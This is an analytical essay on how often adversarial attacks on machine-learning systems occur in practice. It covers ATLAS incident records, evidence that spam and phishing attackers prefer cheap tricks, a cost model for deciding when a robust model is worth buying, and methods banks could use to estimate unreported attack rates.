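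In a second incident in ATLAS, a man got past the identity checks of the company ID.me and filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences that carried other people's details, then wore the same wig for the selfie. The matcher was right that the selfie and the licence showed the same person, but the system had accepted a forged licence. He received at least \$3.4 million before ID.me and the state noticed.

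According to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025), local government staff in Wenzhou wore printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The same month, ATLAS added a test in which the biometrics company iProov used face-swapping software and a substituted camera feed to pass a remote identity check of the kind banks use (SecurityBrief US, *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, 2025). The test shows that the method can work, but not that criminals used it.

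ATLAS includes an attack that used adversarial machine learning against a commercial face identification service, but MITRE's own staff carried it out as an exercise. One case that the database labels an "incident" is a researcher's discovery that the face recognition company Clearview AI had left its private code open to anyone who registered an account. Counting incidents in the database would therefore not give the number of criminal attacks.

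### The argument that attackers choose cheap methods

Attackers of spam and phishing filters seem to make similar choices. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics because these cost less and still work. The six researchers, four of whom worked for technology companies, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then studied three cases in detail.

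Facebook's spam detector has four layers, each of which combines learned models with other techniques. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Query attacks need feedback, but the system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so spammers may not know what stopped them, or even that a model was involved. Earlier studies of attacks on commercial image recognition services had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that the attacks were less effective on the real services.

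The second case was a commercial phishing detector that compares web pages with the websites of known brands. In July 2022, human analysts received some 9,000 samples that it could not classify with confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been known for decades. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of an ATLAS record that matches this case, reports 25 pages with a restyled company name, 23 with a blurred logo and 20 with cropping. The record describes these pages as adversarial examples, although their makers changed the logos by hand.

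These pages are weaker evidence about optimised attacks than they first appear, because the sample may leave out the successful ones. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) studies pages from such a detector, which flags a page as phishing if it looks very similar to a brand's site, treats it as harmless if the similarity is low, and sends it to analysts if the similarity is in between. A successful optimised attack could lower the similarity so much that the page never reached the analysts.

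A phisher who evades the detector still has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages that had evaded the detector to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most people easily recognised some of the pages, but others deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, so a crude trick can be enough to do damage.

The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who is paid for results might prefer the faster method, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes.

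Research papers rarely measure that cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 about attacks on machine learning, three gave a cost in money, and none included the attacker's working time. They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argues that building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature is more expensive than the optimisation.

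The paper makes a good case that attackers mostly use simple methods, at least for spam and phishing. It is less convincing as evidence that nobody uses optimised attacks, which the researchers admit they can't prove. They call for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples after an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a May 2026 paper on detecting network intrusions, still cited them for the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder had used a gradient-based attack.

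The title also doesn't rule out optimised attacks, because some of them require no gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris consider the same question from the defender's side in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper for the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. A model trained to resist attacks usually makes more errors on ordinary inputs, so a company has to decide whether the protection is worth the extra errors.

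Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An error on an ordinary input costs $c_n$, and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The researchers assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. Ignoring the cost of training, the robust model is worth having if

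$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the harm avoided when attacks fail, and the right side is the harm from the extra ordinary errors. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition simplifies to $pA > z$. With an ordinary accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile.

Both assumptions favour the robust model, since real attacks often don't succeed and many defences have failed under stronger tests. Training a robust model can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which adds to its cost. A result against the robust model is therefore fairly reliable, provided the costs and the share of attacks in the formula are right.

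It is unrealistic to assume that a successful attack costs a bank the same as an ordinary error. Under that assumption, if one input in 10,000 is an attack, a defense is worth losing only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack costs \$2,000 and an ordinary error \$5, the limit rises to about 3.7 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude.

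They conclude that most companies don't need robust models yet, but this conclusion depends on values of $p$ they chose by judgement. They put $p$ near zero for white-box attacks, reasoning that someone with that much access could do damage more easily in other ways. For attackers with less knowledge, they rate $p$ as low or medium and call attacks that fool a finished model "realistic".

They also argue that cheaper defences often work better. They reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers. For the tax fraud, they recommend registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, which would have stopped the substituted video without any change to the face matcher. They note that a printed patch worn on a hat to avoid recognition would itself attract attention.

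They also suggest checking a random sample of a model's decisions by hand, which puts an upper limit on $p$. The sample has to be large when attacks are rare. By the calculation used for the FaceSec zeros, an operator would have to check about 30,000 inputs and find no attacks to show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in 10,000. The checkers would also have to recognise every attack they saw.

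Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, banks (including the one in the first section), and companies whose models other businesses build on, and recommend that these organizations invest in robustness. They also expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way to attack its systems.

### Why few known cases do not mean few attacks

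An attack enters the public record only if somebody notices it, works out what happened and reports it. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that security engineers mostly couldn't detect or respond to attacks on machine learning systems. A successful impersonation is especially easy to miss because the system logs it as an ordinary accepted login. If a bank customer later reports a theft, the bank may blame a stolen phone.

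Companies have reasons to keep quiet about attacks they notice, since publicity could embarrass them or attract imitators. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an interview study of practitioners, found evidence of partly automated fraud against machine learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey, includes what its researchers describe as the first estimate of incidents missing from the media. These studies show that the public record is incomplete, but not that the missing attacks used adversarial examples. Judging by the known attacks, most of the missing ones probably didn't.

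Even a complete record of past attacks could predict future ones poorly, because attackers change methods when a cheaper one stops working. In a hypothetical example, a criminal gains \$2,000 from each successful attack on a face login. Substituting the camera feed costs \$50 per attempt and works 30% of the time, for an average profit of \$550. An adversarial mask costs \$300 per attempt and works 40% of the time, for an average profit of \$500. A criminal who knew these figures would always substitute the feed, so the bank's records would include no mask attacks.

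Suppose the bank's app gets much better at detecting substituted feeds, so that only 2% of those attacks succeed. Attackers would then lose \$10 on average each time they tried one, and the mask would become their best choice. The number of masks could jump from zero even though neither the mask nor the face matcher had changed. The same would have happened if the mask's price had fallen from \$300 to \$200, and AI agents that build attacks may well lower such prices.

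The bank still need not assume that such attacks will be frequent. If the mask worked only 10% of the time, the criminal would lose an average of \$100 per attempt, and blocking substituted feeds might send the criminal to another bank. The lack of known cases is good evidence that attackers have had easier options, but much weaker evidence about what they will do once those options disappear.

### Data for an estimate of attack frequency

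The number of reported attacks depends on several quantities that an operator would have to measure. In expectation,

$$K = E \times a \times s \times d \times q$$

Here $K$ is the number of successful attacks reported in a year, $E$ is the exposure (the number of accounts that use the system that year), $a$ is the average number of attempts per account, and $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Operators recognise a share $d$ of the successful attacks and report a share $q$ of those they recognise, so the overall reporting rate is $d \times q$.

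Exposure is the easiest to measure because operators have login records. Attempts are much harder to count because a failed attack looks like a genuine user whom the system wrongly rejected. If 10 million customers each log in 100 times a year and the system rejects 1% of genuine logins, it wrongly rejects 10 million logins a year. If there were also 10,000 failed attacks, they would make up only about one in a thousand rejected logins.

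A bank can measure detection by running attacks on its own test accounts without telling the fraud team and counting how many the team finds. The result applies only to the kinds of attack tested.

Estimates of attack risk can depend heavily on the share of successful attacks that gets reported. Suppose a group of banks with 10 million face login accounts shares its fraud records, which contain 50 successful attacks in a year. Suppose also that 10% of attempts succeed and each success costs \$2,000. The banks don't know whether the records include half of all successful attacks or one in 20, so the year's total could be either 1,000 attempts and \$200,000 in losses or 10,000 attempts and \$2 million in losses.

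| | Reporting rate of 50% | Reporting rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reported successful attacks | 50 | 50 |
| All successful attacks | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts per account per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Total loss per year | \$200,000 | \$2 million |
| Loss per account per year | \$0.02 | \$0.20 |

The same 50 reports lead to estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Chance variation adds much less uncertainty, because a count of 50 is compatible with an expected number of reports between about 37 and 66.

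Whether the banks should buy a more robust model could depend on the reporting rate. Suppose the new model rejects one more genuine login in 10,000, and each rejection costs \$5 in staff time. If each account has 100 logins a year, the extra rejections cost \$0.05 per account per year. If the reporting rate is 50%, stopping every attack would save only \$0.02 per account per year, so the model isn't worth buying. If the rate is 5%, the model could save up to \$0.20.

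Banks can estimate the reporting rate by comparing two independent lists of successful attacks. Suppose the fraud teams find 60 attacks, customers report 40, and 12 are on both lists. The teams found 12 of the 40 cases that customers reported, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all successful attacks, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200, although the two lists together contain only 88. If large thefts are more likely to be on both lists, the true total is probably higher.

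The records should also describe the method of each attack. If none of the 50 reported attacks used an optimised adversarial example, such attacks could still make up to about 6% of successful attacks at 95% confidence, assuming that banks notice and report them as often as other attacks. If they were only a tenth as likely to be noticed and reported, they could make up as much as 38%.
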